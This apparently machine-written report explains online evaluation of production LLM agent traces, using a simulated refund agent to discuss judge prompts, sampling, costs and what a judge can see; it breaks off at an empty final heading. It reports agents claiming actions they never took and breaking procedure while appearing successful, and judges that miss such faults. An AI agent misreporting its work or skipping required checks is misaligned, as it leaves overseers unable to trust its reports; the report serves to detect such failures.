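# Online quality evaluation of production LLM traces: judge scoring, trace clustering and the discovery of failure modes

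## What a production trace is and why its quality has to be judged

Programs built on large language models, such as chatbots and tool-using agents, usually record each run: the user's request, the models and tools the program called, the results of those calls, and the final output the user received. Engineers call this record a trace. Online quality evaluation means scoring a live system's traces automatically, as users receive the replies or soon after, to find out how well the system is doing its job. Other language models do much of the scoring, using written criteria. Other methods compare large numbers of traces to look for recurring faults that nobody had written a criterion for.

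Ordinary software monitoring covers response times, error codes and crashes. A language-model agent can respond quickly, raise no error and still do the wrong thing. A busy system also produces far too many traces for its staff to read. Suppose an online shop has a support agent that looks up orders, checks whether they qualify for a refund and issues refunds, producing 100,000 traces a day. At one minute per trace, one person would need about 1,670 hours to read one day's traces.

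This support agent is the example throughout. It is a simplified version of the simulated refund desk that Mohammadi (2026) built in *trajectory-judge* to test automatic graders. A language model chooses which tools the agent calls. The shop's written procedure requires the agent to look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm eligibility before issuing a refund, refund exactly the authorised amount, and tell the customer only what the records support.

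### One refund, span by span

A customer asks for a refund on a leaking kettle. The trace of that run might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Span | Input | Result | Seconds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | "My kettle leaks. Please refund order 4417." | Reply to the customer | 5.1 | Unset |
| Order lookup | Order 4417 | Kettle, €60, bought 9 days ago | 0.2 | Unset |
| Policy lookup | Product code of the kettle | Refund within 30 days, no fee | 0.1 | Unset |
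| Eligibility check | Order 4417 | Eligible, €60 authorised | 0.3 | Unset |
| Refund | Order 4417, €60 | Refund accepted | 0.6 | Unset |
| Reply | Conversation and tool results | "We have refunded €60 to your card." | 1.5 | Unset |

Each row is a span, the record of one operation. The table omits the model calls in which the agent picks its next tool, which are also spans and account for the remaining 2.4 seconds. In OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, the documentation of a widely used open standard for such records, every span has a start time, an end time, and the identifiers of its trace and its parent span. The parent identifiers link the spans into a tree, with the whole run at the root.

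The status column has three values. "Unset" is the default and means the operation finished without an error. "Error" means something broke, such as a server returning code 500. "Ok" means a developer explicitly marked the span as successful. If a refund tool accepts a payment, the status is therefore "Unset" whether or not the agent should have made the payment.

What else a trace contains depends on how tracing is configured. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* give standard names to agent runs, model calls and tool calls, but they make message text an opt-in field and warn that it is likely to contain personal data. A team that leaves this field off will record timings and token counts but not the text needed to grade the replies.

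One conversation usually produces several traces, because each customer message starts a new one. Together, these traces form a session. Langfuse's *Tracing*, a guide from the maker of a tracing and evaluation platform, gives the example of a customer who asks why a charge appeared twice, then requests a refund of the duplicate, then asks when the money will arrive. That session contains three traces. The distinction matters for grading because an agent could promise a refund in one trace and deny it two messages later, with each reply looking reasonable by itself. Terminology varies. LangChain's *observability concepts*, written for the company's LangSmith platform, uses "run" for a span and "thread" for a session, and research papers often use "trajectory" for a trace.

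### The same refund without the eligibility check

Now suppose the agent goes straight from the policy lookup to the refund. It has seen that the kettle is nine days old and that the policy allows thirty, so it pays out €60 and the trace has no eligibility span. Nothing else in the table changes. The amount is correct, every status is "Unset", and the customer reads the same sentence. The run takes 4.2 seconds instead of 5.1, which is well within the normal variation between requests.

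The payment tool does not stop the agent. In Mohammadi's simulation, it rejects a refund only if the order does not exist, the shop has already refunded it, or the amount is not positive or exceeds the order total. Mohammadi deliberately left out an eligibility test, reasoning that a real payments interface would behave the same way. This customer was due the money, so the shop has lost nothing yet. It will lose money when the agent takes the same shortcut on an order that belongs to someone else, or on an item the shop does not take back.

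A failure of this kind is a silent failure: it raises no error and need not show in the final result. (Mohammadi uses "silent" more narrowly, for faults that leave the correct refund or escalation in place, and counts a refund of the wrong amount as "loud". Since the payment tool accepts the wrong amount without complaint, it is a silent failure in the sense used here.)

Silent failures take several forms and are common on benchmarks. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems in which several agents work together, classed about 75% of the failures it observed as silent, meaning that the response looked plausible but was unusable and the system raised no error. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", where the agent reports that it has done something but the database shows that it has not. Among 1,730 failed runs on a customer-service benchmark,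 false success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks, 47% in retail tasks and 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the system's state independently. Advani assigned the labels by matching phrases in the agent's closing message, and human readers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

The kettle refund belongs to a different group, which *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls "corrupt success". In these runs the agent reaches the right end state but breaks rules on the way. The paper re-examined runs that an airline and retail benchmark had scored as successes and found violations in 27% to 78% of them, depending on the model and the domain. A language model graded the runs for violations, so the percentages are subject to its errors. These studies show that a completed task and a clean error log are weak evidence of good work,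 but none of them measured a live shop, so their rates can't be assumed to hold for one.

A few lines of code would catch the missing eligibility check, and code is the right tool for any condition that a programmer can state exactly. Other conditions require a person or a model to read the trace and judge it. Mohammadi wrote eight rules for the simulated desk and planted six types of fault. The rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. They missed invented promises in the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", because no rule parsed prose, and they missed calls to the wrong tool. Mohammadi later tried a stricter rule that required the exact sequence of steps. It caught all 50 of the wrong-tool faults, but when a real model drove the agent, it also flagged 27 of 47 runs that the original rules had passed, mostly because the agent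 had escalated a case more than once.

### Grading with and without an answer key

An evaluator is any automatic check, by code or a language model, that attaches a score or a label to a trace. Evaluators work in two settings and can establish quite different things in each.

Offline evaluation runs the system on a fixed set of cases before a release. In most designs, each case includes the correct outcome, for example that the agent should refund €60 for order 4417, a nine-day-old order for a kettle. The evaluator can then compare what the agent did with what it should have done. Offline evaluation does not cover situations that whoever wrote the cases failed to imagine, such as a customer who wants a refund on one item of a two-item order and an exchange on the other.

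Online evaluation scores live traffic, for which nobody has worked out the right answers in advance. LangChain's *evaluation concepts* distinguish online from offline evaluation by this lack of reference outputs, which means that correctness can be checked against an expected answer only offline. Somebody would have to handle the customer's request a second time to produce a reference for a live trace.

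An online evaluator has the trace and can be given the shop's written procedure, so it can still check whether the refund equals the authorised amount, whether the reply matches the tool results, and whether the required steps took place. The trace cannot show whether the kettle really leaked or whether the order database held the wrong purchase date, so grading it cannot detect failures that depend on those facts.

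In practice, teams use online and offline evaluation together. Langfuse's *Core Concepts* describes a loop in which a team finds an unexpected case through online evaluation and adds it to the offline set, and later versions of the system must pass that case before release.

### How language models came to grade text

For decades researchers scored machine-written text by comparing it with a reference text. BLEU, the best-known measure, counts the short word sequences that the two share. This works tolerably for translation, where a good output tends to resemble the reference, but badly for free-form replies. If the reference is "We have refunded €60 to your card", the reply "We have not refunded €60 to your card" contains all seven of its words in the same order but means the opposite. "Your money is on its way back" conveys much the same news but shares only one word with the reference.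 Later measures compare meanings instead of words, but Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, point out that these too fail to capture what people prefer in a model's output. Live traffic poses a more basic problem for both kinds of measure because it comes with no reference text.

The alternative is to have a language model do the grading. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had strong models grade chatbot answers and compared the verdicts with the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. The models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. G-Eval, which Yang Liu and colleagues published the same year, used GPT-4 as the grader and had it reason step by step before giving a score.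 These results gave the method credibility, and it spread quickly. But they concerned preferences among chatbot answers, which are easier to grade than a refund procedure with a missing step.

A language model in this role is called a judge. Biskupski and Kleber define a judge as one model together with one prompt, so changing either produces a new judge with its own error rates. The prompt contains a rubric, the written criteria for grading. For the support agent, a rubric might read: "Report a failure if the agent issued a refund before an eligibility check had succeeded, or if the reply asserts anything that no tool result supports." According to Langfuse's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a typical prompt also includes the user's input, the output to grade and, optionally, a reference answer. On live traffic, the judge commonly scores a filtered sample of traces, and the platform stores each score with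 its trace.

### Sensitivity, specificity and J

Judges sometimes miss failures and sometimes raise false alarms, and a single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error. To keep them separate, this report always uses "positive" to mean a failure, just as a positive medical test indicates disease. A judge "flags" a trace when it reports a failure in it.

Mohammadi's experiment supplies a set of counts. It had 300 runs with one planted fault each and 100 clean runs, and one of the judges received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply:

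| | Real failure | Sound run |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 184 | 33 |
| Judge does not flag it | 116 | 67 |
| Total | 300 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags: 184 / 300 = 0.613. Specificity is the share of sound runs that it leaves alone: 67 / 100 = 0.67. Youden's J combines them:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.613 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.283

J also equals the flag rate on failures minus the flag rate on sound runs, here 61.3% minus 33%. This makes J useful for checking whether a judge does better than chance. A judge that flags 60% of traces at random has a sensitivity of 0.6, a specificity of 0.4 and a J of 0, while a perfect judge has a J of 1.

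Sensitivity can be very misleading on its own. Mohammadi also tried a smaller model as judge, and it caught 99% of the faults. But it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, so its specificity was 0 and its J was −0.01.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), which studies tools that return wrong data without an error, reports better figures. A judge given the results of an automatic consistency check flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the clean ones, for a specificity of 0.861 and a J of 0.685. The faults and tasks differ from Mohammadi's, so the gap between 0.283 and 0.685 does not show which judge is better.

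### What the operator wants to find out

The person who runs the support agent wants to know how often the failures already on the list occur, such as how many of today's 100,000 traces contain a refund without an eligibility check or a promise the shop cannot keep. The number of traces a judge flags can be very different from the number that fail. If 5% of the traces (5,000) fail, the reply-only judge from the table would flag about 34,400, and only about 3,100 of those would be real failures.

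The operator also wants to find failures that the rubric misses because its author didn't think of them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed one production agent system for eight weeks. The system's thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks blocked 87% of incidents from recurring, but they prevented none of the new kinds of incident. The best detector was a person reading the output. With 100,000 traces a day, that person has to choose which ones to read, and one way to choose is clustering, which groups similar traces.

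## How an online evaluator scores live traffic

To score live traffic, a team sets up an evaluator, which defines how to score, and a rule, which defines what to score. *Set up production evaluations with ease* (Wochinger, 2026) describes this division for Langfuse, and *Configure online evaluation* describes the same one for Grafana's monitoring product. One rule can trigger several evaluators, so a team can run a code check and a judge on the same traces.

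### From logged trace to stored score

Suppose the agent has refunded €60 for the kettle and ends its reply with "The money will be in your account tomorrow morning." Neither the policy nor any tool result gave a payment date. The trace gets its score in six steps:

1. The agent's program sends its spans to the tracing platform.
2. A rule tests the trace against its filters. LangChain lists filters for runs that call a particular tool, runs that a user rated poorly, runs with certain metadata (such as enterprise customers) and runs that scored low on another evaluator. The shop's rule keeps traces that contain a refund call.
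3. The rule applies a sampling rate. At a rate of 0.1, about one matching trace in ten goes forward.
4. A worker process takes the trace from a queue, copies chosen fields into the judge's prompt and calls the judge model. In Langfuse this happens outside the application, so a slow judge does not delay the agent.
5. The judge returns a verdict and a reason in a format that a program can parse.
6. The platform stores both with the trace. Charts show the scores over time, and an alert goes out if they cross a threshold.

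Copying the fields is easy to get wrong. In Langfuse's example, a trip-planning agent's trace holds three threads of messages: a guardrail call that checks the request, the main agent's work and a sub-agent's draft itinerary. By default the judge receives the first thread. A team that keeps the default will grade the guardrail call instead of the answer the user received, and the scores may look normal. Langfuse records every judge call as its own trace, so the team can catch such mistakes by reading the exact prompt.

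Judge calls also fail. When the model's provider limits the request rate, Langfuse retries up to four times over about two hours and then records an error, leaving the trace without a score. If long traces fail more often than short ones, the remaining scores will describe mostly short traces. Akka, a software platform, lists three outcomes besides pass and fail in its evaluation documentation: the evaluator abstained, it had nothing to read, or it broke. Akka's pass rate excludes cases where there was nothing to read. A count of unscored traces next to the pass rate would show how much is missing.

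Changing the judge model can make the pass rate jump even though the agent works as before. In Langfuse, updating a project's default model switches every evaluator that relies on the default. Choosing a dedicated model for an evaluator prevents this switch. A team that wants to change models can first run the old and new judges on the same sample of traffic. Langfuse added this feature in August 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

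### A judge prompt for the refund agent

This prompt covers the invented payment date and similar faults. The platform replaces the words in braces with fields from the trace.

```
You are checking replies from a shop's support agent.

Criterion: Does the reply state or promise anything about the order,
the refund or the customer's account that neither the refund policy
nor a tool result supports?

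The judge returns "yes" if the reply contains at least one unsupported statement, even if the reply is otherwise correct and polite. It returns "no" if every statement that needs support has it. Greetings, apologies and thanks need no support. It returns "cannot_tell" if the reply or the tool results are missing.

Refund policy: {policy}
Customer's message: {customer_message}
Tool calls and results: {tool_calls_and_results}
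Agent's reply: {reply}

Return only JSON, in this order:
{"reason": "one sentence that quotes the statement at issue",
 "unsupported_claim": "yes", "no" or "cannot_tell"}
```

For the kettle trace, a correct verdict would be "yes", with a reason such as "The reply promises the money 'tomorrow morning', but no tool result or policy gives a payment date." The judge writes the reason first so that it can influence the verdict, since a language model produces its output in order. The reason also lets a person see quickly whether a flag deserves attention.

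The wording follows advice in Pydantic's *LLM-as-a-judge*, a page about the company's Logfire platform. Pydantic recommends naming a specific fault, since a judge can apply "invents a policy exception" more consistently than "is helpful". Because judges tend to be lenient, it also recommends stating what does not count as a pass. Finally, it recommends keeping each rubric to one question. A rubric that covered both the eligibility check and the reply would return one verdict for two faults, and the chart would not show which had become more common.

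In this prompt, "yes" means a failure, so the shop has to configure the platform to treat it as one. Grafana's product stores a true/false score but doesn't record a pass or fail until someone specifies which value counts as a pass.

### Span, trace or session

The same judge model can grade one operation, one run or a whole conversation:

| Level | What the judge receives | A fault it can catch | When it can score |
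|---|---|---|---|
| Span | One operation, such as the final reply | A rude reply | Once the span arrives |
| Trace | The messages and tool results of one run | A payment date that no tool returned | Once the trace stops receiving spans |
| Session | Every trace in the conversation | A refund promised in one reply and denied two messages later | Once the conversation has gone idle |

Wider scope costs more because the judge has to process more text. If a trace is 4,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), a session of five such traces is about 20,000. *Evaluate Individual Operations* (Mayerhofer and Pakzad, 2026) announced span-level judging for Langfuse in February 2026 and gave speed and precision as the reasons. The judge has less context at this level, because a Langfuse span evaluator receives the matching span without its siblings or children. A judge that received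 only the kettle reply could not check whether a tool had returned a payment date.

The level also changes what an average means. Langfuse attaches one score per matching span per evaluator, so a trace with five matching spans contributes five scores. An average over spans therefore gives more weight to traces with more matching spans, and it does not measure the share of the shop's customers who received a bad answer.

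### Pass/fail or a scale

Judges can return a yes/no verdict, a category or a number. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) recommends pass/fail because it forces the team to write clear criteria and makes the judge easier to align with people's preferences. Pydantic prefers pass/fail when something depends on the verdict, and a score from 0 to 1 for a quality that varies by degree.

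A pass/fail score works well for checking whether the refund agent made an unsupported claim, but it doesn't record severity. A vague delivery estimate and a false promise of €500 both count as one failure. A separate severity category records the difference without making the judge choose between a 0.6 and a 0.7.

Combining several scores into one number can hide a serious decline in one of them. LangChain offers composite scores, and its example weights accuracy at 70%, clarity at 20% and conciseness at 10%. Suppose accuracy falls by 10 points while clarity rises by 20 and conciseness by 30. The composite stays the same (−7 + 4 + 3 = 0), even though more customers receive wrong answers.

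### Before the refund or after it

An inline evaluator runs before the agent's action takes effect. It can stop a wrong refund, but it delays every request it covers and blocks some sound ones. Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged 33 of 100 clean runs, and a judge with that error rate would hold up a third of the shop's sound replies. Scoring after the fact adds no delay, and a false alarm takes up only a reviewer's time, but a wrong refund has already been paid by the time the evaluator flags it.

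An evaluator can run inline only if it is fast enough. According to Langfuse, code evaluators take milliseconds and judges take seconds to minutes. Code should therefore check the eligibility rule before the refund tool runs, while a judge can grade the wording of the reply later. Newer models narrow the gap for simple questions. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) advertises answers up to ten times faster than those from the same model through the company's ordinary interface.

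### Code on every trace, a judge on a sample

Code takes little enough compute to run on all traffic, and it always gives the same verdict on the same input. *Code evaluators* (Wochinger, 2026) lists suitable uses, including checking required tool arguments and business rules. For the refund agent, a short function can check each refund span for an earlier successful eligibility check on the same order and compare the authorised amount with the amount paid. If 100 of the day's 100,000 traces lack the eligibility check, the function finds all 100.

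A judge usually costs too much for that, so the shop scores a sample. At a sampling rate of 1%, the judge grades about 1,000 traces a day. If *s* is the sampling rate and *F* the number of failing traces, then

probability that the sample contains no failure = (1 − *s*)^*F*

because each failing trace has a chance of 1 − *s* of being left out. With *F* = 100, this is 0.99^100 = 0.366. A failure that affects 1 trace in 1,000 thus appears in the sample once a day on average, and on 37% of days it does not appear at all.

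| Failure affects | Failing traces a day | Average in the sample | Days with none | Weeks with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trace in 20 | 5,000 | 50 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1 trace in 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 37% | 0.1% |
| 1 trace in 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 49% |

A 1% sample therefore works well for common failures. If 5% of traces fail, the estimate from the sample will usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. The sample works poorly for rare failures, and an increase in them is hard to detect. If it contains an average of one failure a day, it will contain two or more on 26% of days even when the failure rate hasn't changed, so a count of two is only weak evidence that the rate has doubled. The shop would need to sample 3% of its traffic to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100 failures on a given day.

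These figures assume a judge that makes no mistakes. Mohammadi's reply-only judge caught 61.3% of failures. At that rate, the share of days without a correct flag would rise from 37% to 54%. The correct flags would also be hard to find among about 330 false alarms a day.

### Filters, oversampling and the raw average

Filtering traces before sampling directs the same number of judge calls to traces where a failure can occur. Suppose 20,000 of the day's traces contain a refund call, and all 100 failures of some kind are among them. If the judge grades 1,000 of those 20,000, the sampling rate rises to 5%, and the sample contains five failures on average and none on only 0.6% of days. But the filter can also exclude failures. If an agent announces a refund without calling the refund tool, the kind of false success that Advani studied, the trace would never reach the judge.

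Oversampling keeps all traffic in play but takes more from the suspicious part. Say that customers gave a thumbs-down on 2,000 traces, of which 30% contain a failure, and that 2% of the other 98,000 do. The true failure rate is 2,560 in 100,000, or 2.56%. The shop judges 500 traces from each group:

| Group | Traces | Judged | Failures found | Traces that each judged trace represents | Estimated failures |
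|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | 2,000 | 500 | 150 | 4 | 600 |
| All others | 98,000 | 500 | 10 | 196 | 1,960 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 160 | | 2,560 |

The sample gives people 160 failures to study, while a plain 1% sample would have given them about 26. But the raw average of the judge's scores is 16%, more than six times the true failure rate. That average also depends on how the shop divides its judge calls. If the shop switches to 250 thumbs-down traces and 750 others, the average drops to 9% even though the agent hasn't changed.

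Weighting removes this distortion by counting each judged trace once for every trace it represents. This gives the last column of the table and the correct 2.56%. The shop has to store the sampling rate with each score. The weighted estimate is somewhat noisier than one from a plain sample of the same size, with a standard error of 0.61 percentage points against 0.50. Weighting corrects only for the choice of traces, so the judge's own errors need a separate correction.

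### Models that return only a probability

Since September 2026 several companies have offered decision models, which answer a fixed question without writing text. The user supplies the material and the permitted answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer. *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) describes three types of question for both OpenAI's model and TypeSafe's rival, Jev: yes/no, a choice among options, and a score. For the kettle trace, a model asked "Does the reply contain a claim that no tool result supports?" might return 0.83 for "yes". *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, 2026) announced a similar judge from Microsoft in November.

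The saving means giving up the written reason, so a person who opens a flagged trace has to find the fault unaided. The shop also has to choose the probability at which a trace is flagged. Husain and Saha show why the usual default of 0.50 can fail. If a model gave every failure 0.40 and every sound trace 0.10, a threshold of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but a threshold of 0.50 would catch nothing. They tested six decision models on 100 human-labelled traces from an apartment-leasing agent. With a suitable threshold, three of the six could catch at least 80% of the failures while at least 80% of their flags were correct. The share of correct flags would fall on live traffic where failures are rarer.

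A returned probability also may not match the chance of being right. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), Jev sorted customers' messages into 77 categories. Answers with a stated confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Adjusting the probabilities with a single parameter, fitted on 50 labelled messages, cut the error by a third. Sorting messages is a different task from finding failures, so the shop would have to repeat the test on its own traces.

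An evaluator can still use a judge's low confidence as a signal to call a stronger judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared Jev with sixteen other judges. On ordinary preference questions and on factual claims with the evidence supplied, Jev came within three percentage points of the strongest judge at 0.36% of its fee. The gap widened when a verdict required checking a derivation or when a wrong answer was elaborately written. Accepting Jev's confident verdicts and passing the rest to the stronger judge kept 99% of that judge's accuracy at lower cost.

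### What judging costs

Langfuse puts a typical judge call at $0.01 to $0.10. Prices for small models are far lower. Willison gives $0.042 per million input tokens for Jev and $0.10 for OpenAI's decision model, with no charge for output. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists $0.20 per million input tokens for a small general-purpose model, which charges for output as well. If prompt and trace together come to 4,000 tokens, the shop would pay per day:

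| Judge | All 100,000 traces | 1% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | $16.80 | $0.17 |
| OpenAI decision model | $40 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, input only | $80 | $0.80 |
| Langfuse's typical range | $1,000 to $10,000 | $10 to $100 |

How much a decision model saves depends on what it replaces. Parikh (2026), in *To Make, or to Buy*, estimated that 400,000 short queries would cost $13 with a small general model and $4.20 with Jev, about a third as much. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the strongest judge cost nearly 280 times as much as Jev. At these prices, the shop could ask a decision model a simple question about every trace and send only uncertain cases to the expensive judge. If 10% of traces went to a judge at $0.01 a call, the daily bill would be about $117.

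Platforms help users control costs. Langfuse's *Evaluate Production Traffic* tells users to review the past week's volume of matching traffic and the estimated cost before they turn on a rule. LangChain's LangSmith has a weekly spending limit, and once an evaluator reaches it, scoring stops until Monday unless someone raises the limit. A team that reaches the limit on Thursday will have no scores for its weekend traffic, which may differ from traffic during the rest of the week.

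### Dividing a fixed number of judge calls

A judge can score the same reply differently on repeated calls, because language models usually generate text partly at random. A team can reduce this noise by averaging the scores from several calls. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) shows how to divide a fixed number of calls among replies so that the largest error in any reply's average score is as small as possible.

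If the scores for reply *i* have variance σᵢ², the average of *nᵢ* calls has variance σᵢ²/*nᵢ*. The largest of these values is smallest when they are all equal, which means giving each reply calls in proportion to its variance:

*nᵢ* = *B* × σᵢ² / (sum of all the variances)

For example, if three replies have variances of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.5 and the budget is 60 calls, the formula gives them 3, 12 and 45 calls, and each average has a standard error of 0.18. With an equal split of 20 calls each, the average for the most variable reply would have a standard error of 0.27.

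In practice nobody knows the variances beforehand, so the paper's algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, first estimates them by calling the judge equally often on every reply. It then makes each further call on the reply with the highest ratio of estimated variance to calls so far. It deliberately uses a high estimate so that it doesn't neglect a reply whose first few scores happen to be similar.

Saha and colleagues tested ROBIN-HOOD on 1,000 prompts and responses from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings. Two small models scored each response 30 times on each of four qualities, and the experiment simulated judge calls by drawing from those scores. With GPT-4.1 nano grading helpfulness and 50,000 calls, the largest error was 0.413 under an equal split and 0.265 under ROBIN-HOOD. Doubling the equal split to 100,000 calls reduced its largest error to 0.291. The paper concludes that the method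 roughly halves the number of calls needed, but its full results are more mixed. With 50,000 calls, ROBIN-HOOD beat an equal split of 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of model and quality and fell somewhat short in the other four. The method also depends on tuning its opening round, which used about 20,000 calls in the main experiments. When the researchers shortened that round to about 11,000 calls, the advantage had disappeared by 50,000 calls.

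Judging each reply several times suits a small set of replies that each need an accurate score, for instance before the shop reverses a refund. An operator who wants the average quality of live traffic should judge each trace once. Suppose true quality varies between traces with variance τ², and repeated calls on one trace vary with variance σ². Judging *n* traces *m* times each gives the overall average a variance of (τ² + σ²/*m*)/*n*. With a budget of *B* = *nm* calls, that equals (*m*τ² + σ²)/*B*, which is smallest when *m* = 1.

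### Ratings, rephrasing and abandonment

Customers also provide evidence about quality, at no charge per trace. Some click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while others rephrase their question or leave before the agent has solved their problem. Platforms can store ratings as scores. Pakzad (2026), in *Boolean LLM-as-a-Judge Scores*, suggests having a judge mark whether a user disagrees with the assistant, so the shop can count objections made in conversation.

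These signals can reveal facts that the trace lacks. For example, a customer may write "the money never came" after the refund tool returned "accepted". But the customers who respond are not typical. Suppose 5% of traces fail, 10% of the customers affected click thumbs-down, and 1% of the other customers click thumbs-up. The shop receives 500 negative ratings and 950 positive ones, so 34% of its ratings are negative although only 5% of its traces failed.

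Ratings also measure satisfaction, which doesn't always match whether the agent acted correctly. A customer may click thumbs-up after receiving a refund that breaches the policy, or thumbs-down after the agent rightly refuses a request. The customer with the leaking kettle can't see that the agent skipped the eligibility check, so no rating will reveal it.

The other signals are even more ambiguous. A rephrased question may mean that the agent misunderstood, or that the customer thought of another detail. A customer who leaves without another word may have given up or got what they wanted. All three signals are more useful for choosing which traces to judge than for estimating how many fail.

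## What the judge has to see

The judge's view is the part of the trace that the platform copies into the judge's prompt, and it limits what the judge can detect. For example, a judge that receives only the agent's reply, as the customer does, can't tell whether the agent checked eligibility.

A judge prompt commonly contains only the user's message and the final answer, sometimes with a rubric. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) notes that standard judge templates have no place for the policy a system was meant to follow or the tools it called. The prompt in the previous section also includes the refund policy and the tool results.

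### Two runs, one prompt

The limit follows from a short argument:

1. A judge's verdict depends only on its prompt, apart from any randomness in how the model generates text.
2. Some failures leave the prompt unchanged. If the view is the customer's message and the reply, the kettle refund gives the same prompt with the eligibility check as without it.
3. The judge is therefore equally likely to flag both runs.

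In symbols, let V(*t*) be the view of trace *t*. If a faulty run *f* and a sound run *s* have V(*f*) = V(*s*), then

P(flag | *f*) = P(flag | *s*)

A judge that flags the sound refund 30% of the time will flag the faulty one just as often. A more capable model might flag both 5% of the time, but it still can't tell them apart.

The argument does not cover a judge that can look things up, for example by querying the order database, because the results give it more input. If the agent skips the check mainly on expensive orders, a judge without lookups can still catch more failures than chance would by flagging those orders. But it can't tell a skipped check from a completed one on the same order.

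A team can test whether a view of the trace exposes a particular fault before paying for any judge calls. It takes a sound trace, makes a copy with the fault inserted, and builds the judge prompt from each. If the two prompts are identical, the view hides the fault and no judge model can detect it.

### Six faults and their clean originals

Mohammadi measured how far this limit can distort a judge's apparent performance. A fixed script handled every case on the simulated refund desk correctly, from verifying the customer to sending the reply. A second program then changed one step of a correct run and replayed the altered run, so all the tool results were genuine. This gave 50 runs for each of six faults, and Mohammadi added 100 clean runs.

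Two judges used the same model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. One was the reply-only judge introduced earlier. The other, the step judge, also received every thought, tool call and tool result, and was told to check each step against the written procedure.

Because every faulty run has a clean original, the experiment can report paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

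Youden's J subtracts the flag rate on all sound runs from the flag rate on faulty runs, whereas paired discrimination subtracts the flag rate on the same cases without the fault. For example, the reply-only judge flagged 25 of the 50 replies with an invented promise and 17 of their 50 originals, so its paired discrimination is 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16.

| Fault | Reply changed? | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: paired | Step judge: flagged | Step judge: paired |
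|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requested the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunded without an eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunded an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stopped before acting | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |
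| All faults | | 61% | 0.16 | 86% | 0.83 |
| Clean runs (false alarms) | | 33% | | 0% | |

The paired figures cover the 251 faulty runs whose originals were among the 100 clean runs.

The reply-only judge tended to flag refunds whether or not the agent had checked eligibility. It flagged 74% of the refunds without a check and 33% of all clean runs, which would give a J of 0.41 for this fault. But it flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund and only 10 of the 66 that ended with the agent escalating the case. Because the fault can occur only in runs that end in a refund, comparing them with all clean runs inflates J. When each faulty run is compared with its own original, the 0.41 disappears.

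Recall (also called sensitivity) can also change without any change in detection. Mohammadi later reran the same model with the same request-and-reply view on a newer version of the serving software. The reply-only judge flagged the first four faults in the table 20% to 26% of the time, down from 34% to 76%, but its paired discrimination on them was zero both times.

### The steps, the question and the unchecked promise

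The two judges had been given different instructions as well as different information, so Mohammadi ran a follow-up that varied the two separately. A judge that received all the steps but had to assess only the reply scored 0.69 on the faults that leave the reply unchanged, against 1.00 for one told to check each step. The reply-only judge flagged all 100 refunds with a skipped check or a wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 redundant order lookups. Asking for a step-by-step check without supplying the steps achieved nothing. The judge therefore needed the steps, and the instruction affected whether it reported the less conspicuous faults.

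The step judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, although it could see everything it needed to catch them. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the trace. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In 11 of the misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it.

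The judge caught one of the four promises Mohammadi used, an apology voucher, in all 8 runs, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A majority vote over three verdicts tripled the cost and brought no measurable gain, because most misses had no flag among the three verdicts. Mohammadi did not test a judge that is asked a single question about the reply, as in the previous section's prompt, so it is unclear whether a narrower question would solve the problem.

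The zero for unchanged replies holds for any model with that view. The other figures come from one small model on one simulated desk, with scripted runs that each contain a single fault. Runs by a real agent were harder to judge. When the same model drove the agent through 60 cases, automatic checks found 13 failures, all early stops. The step judge flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 scripted early stops in the same series of tests. It also flagged 4 of the 47 runs that passed the checks.

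None of the agent's 60 replies matched the script's word for word. A real failure may therefore alter the reply in ways that the injected faults did not. For example, the agent always stated the amount it had refunded, while the reply in the scripted wrong-amount faults still gave the authorised amount. There were no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, which could mean thousands of false alarms a day at the shop.

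### When the source is missing

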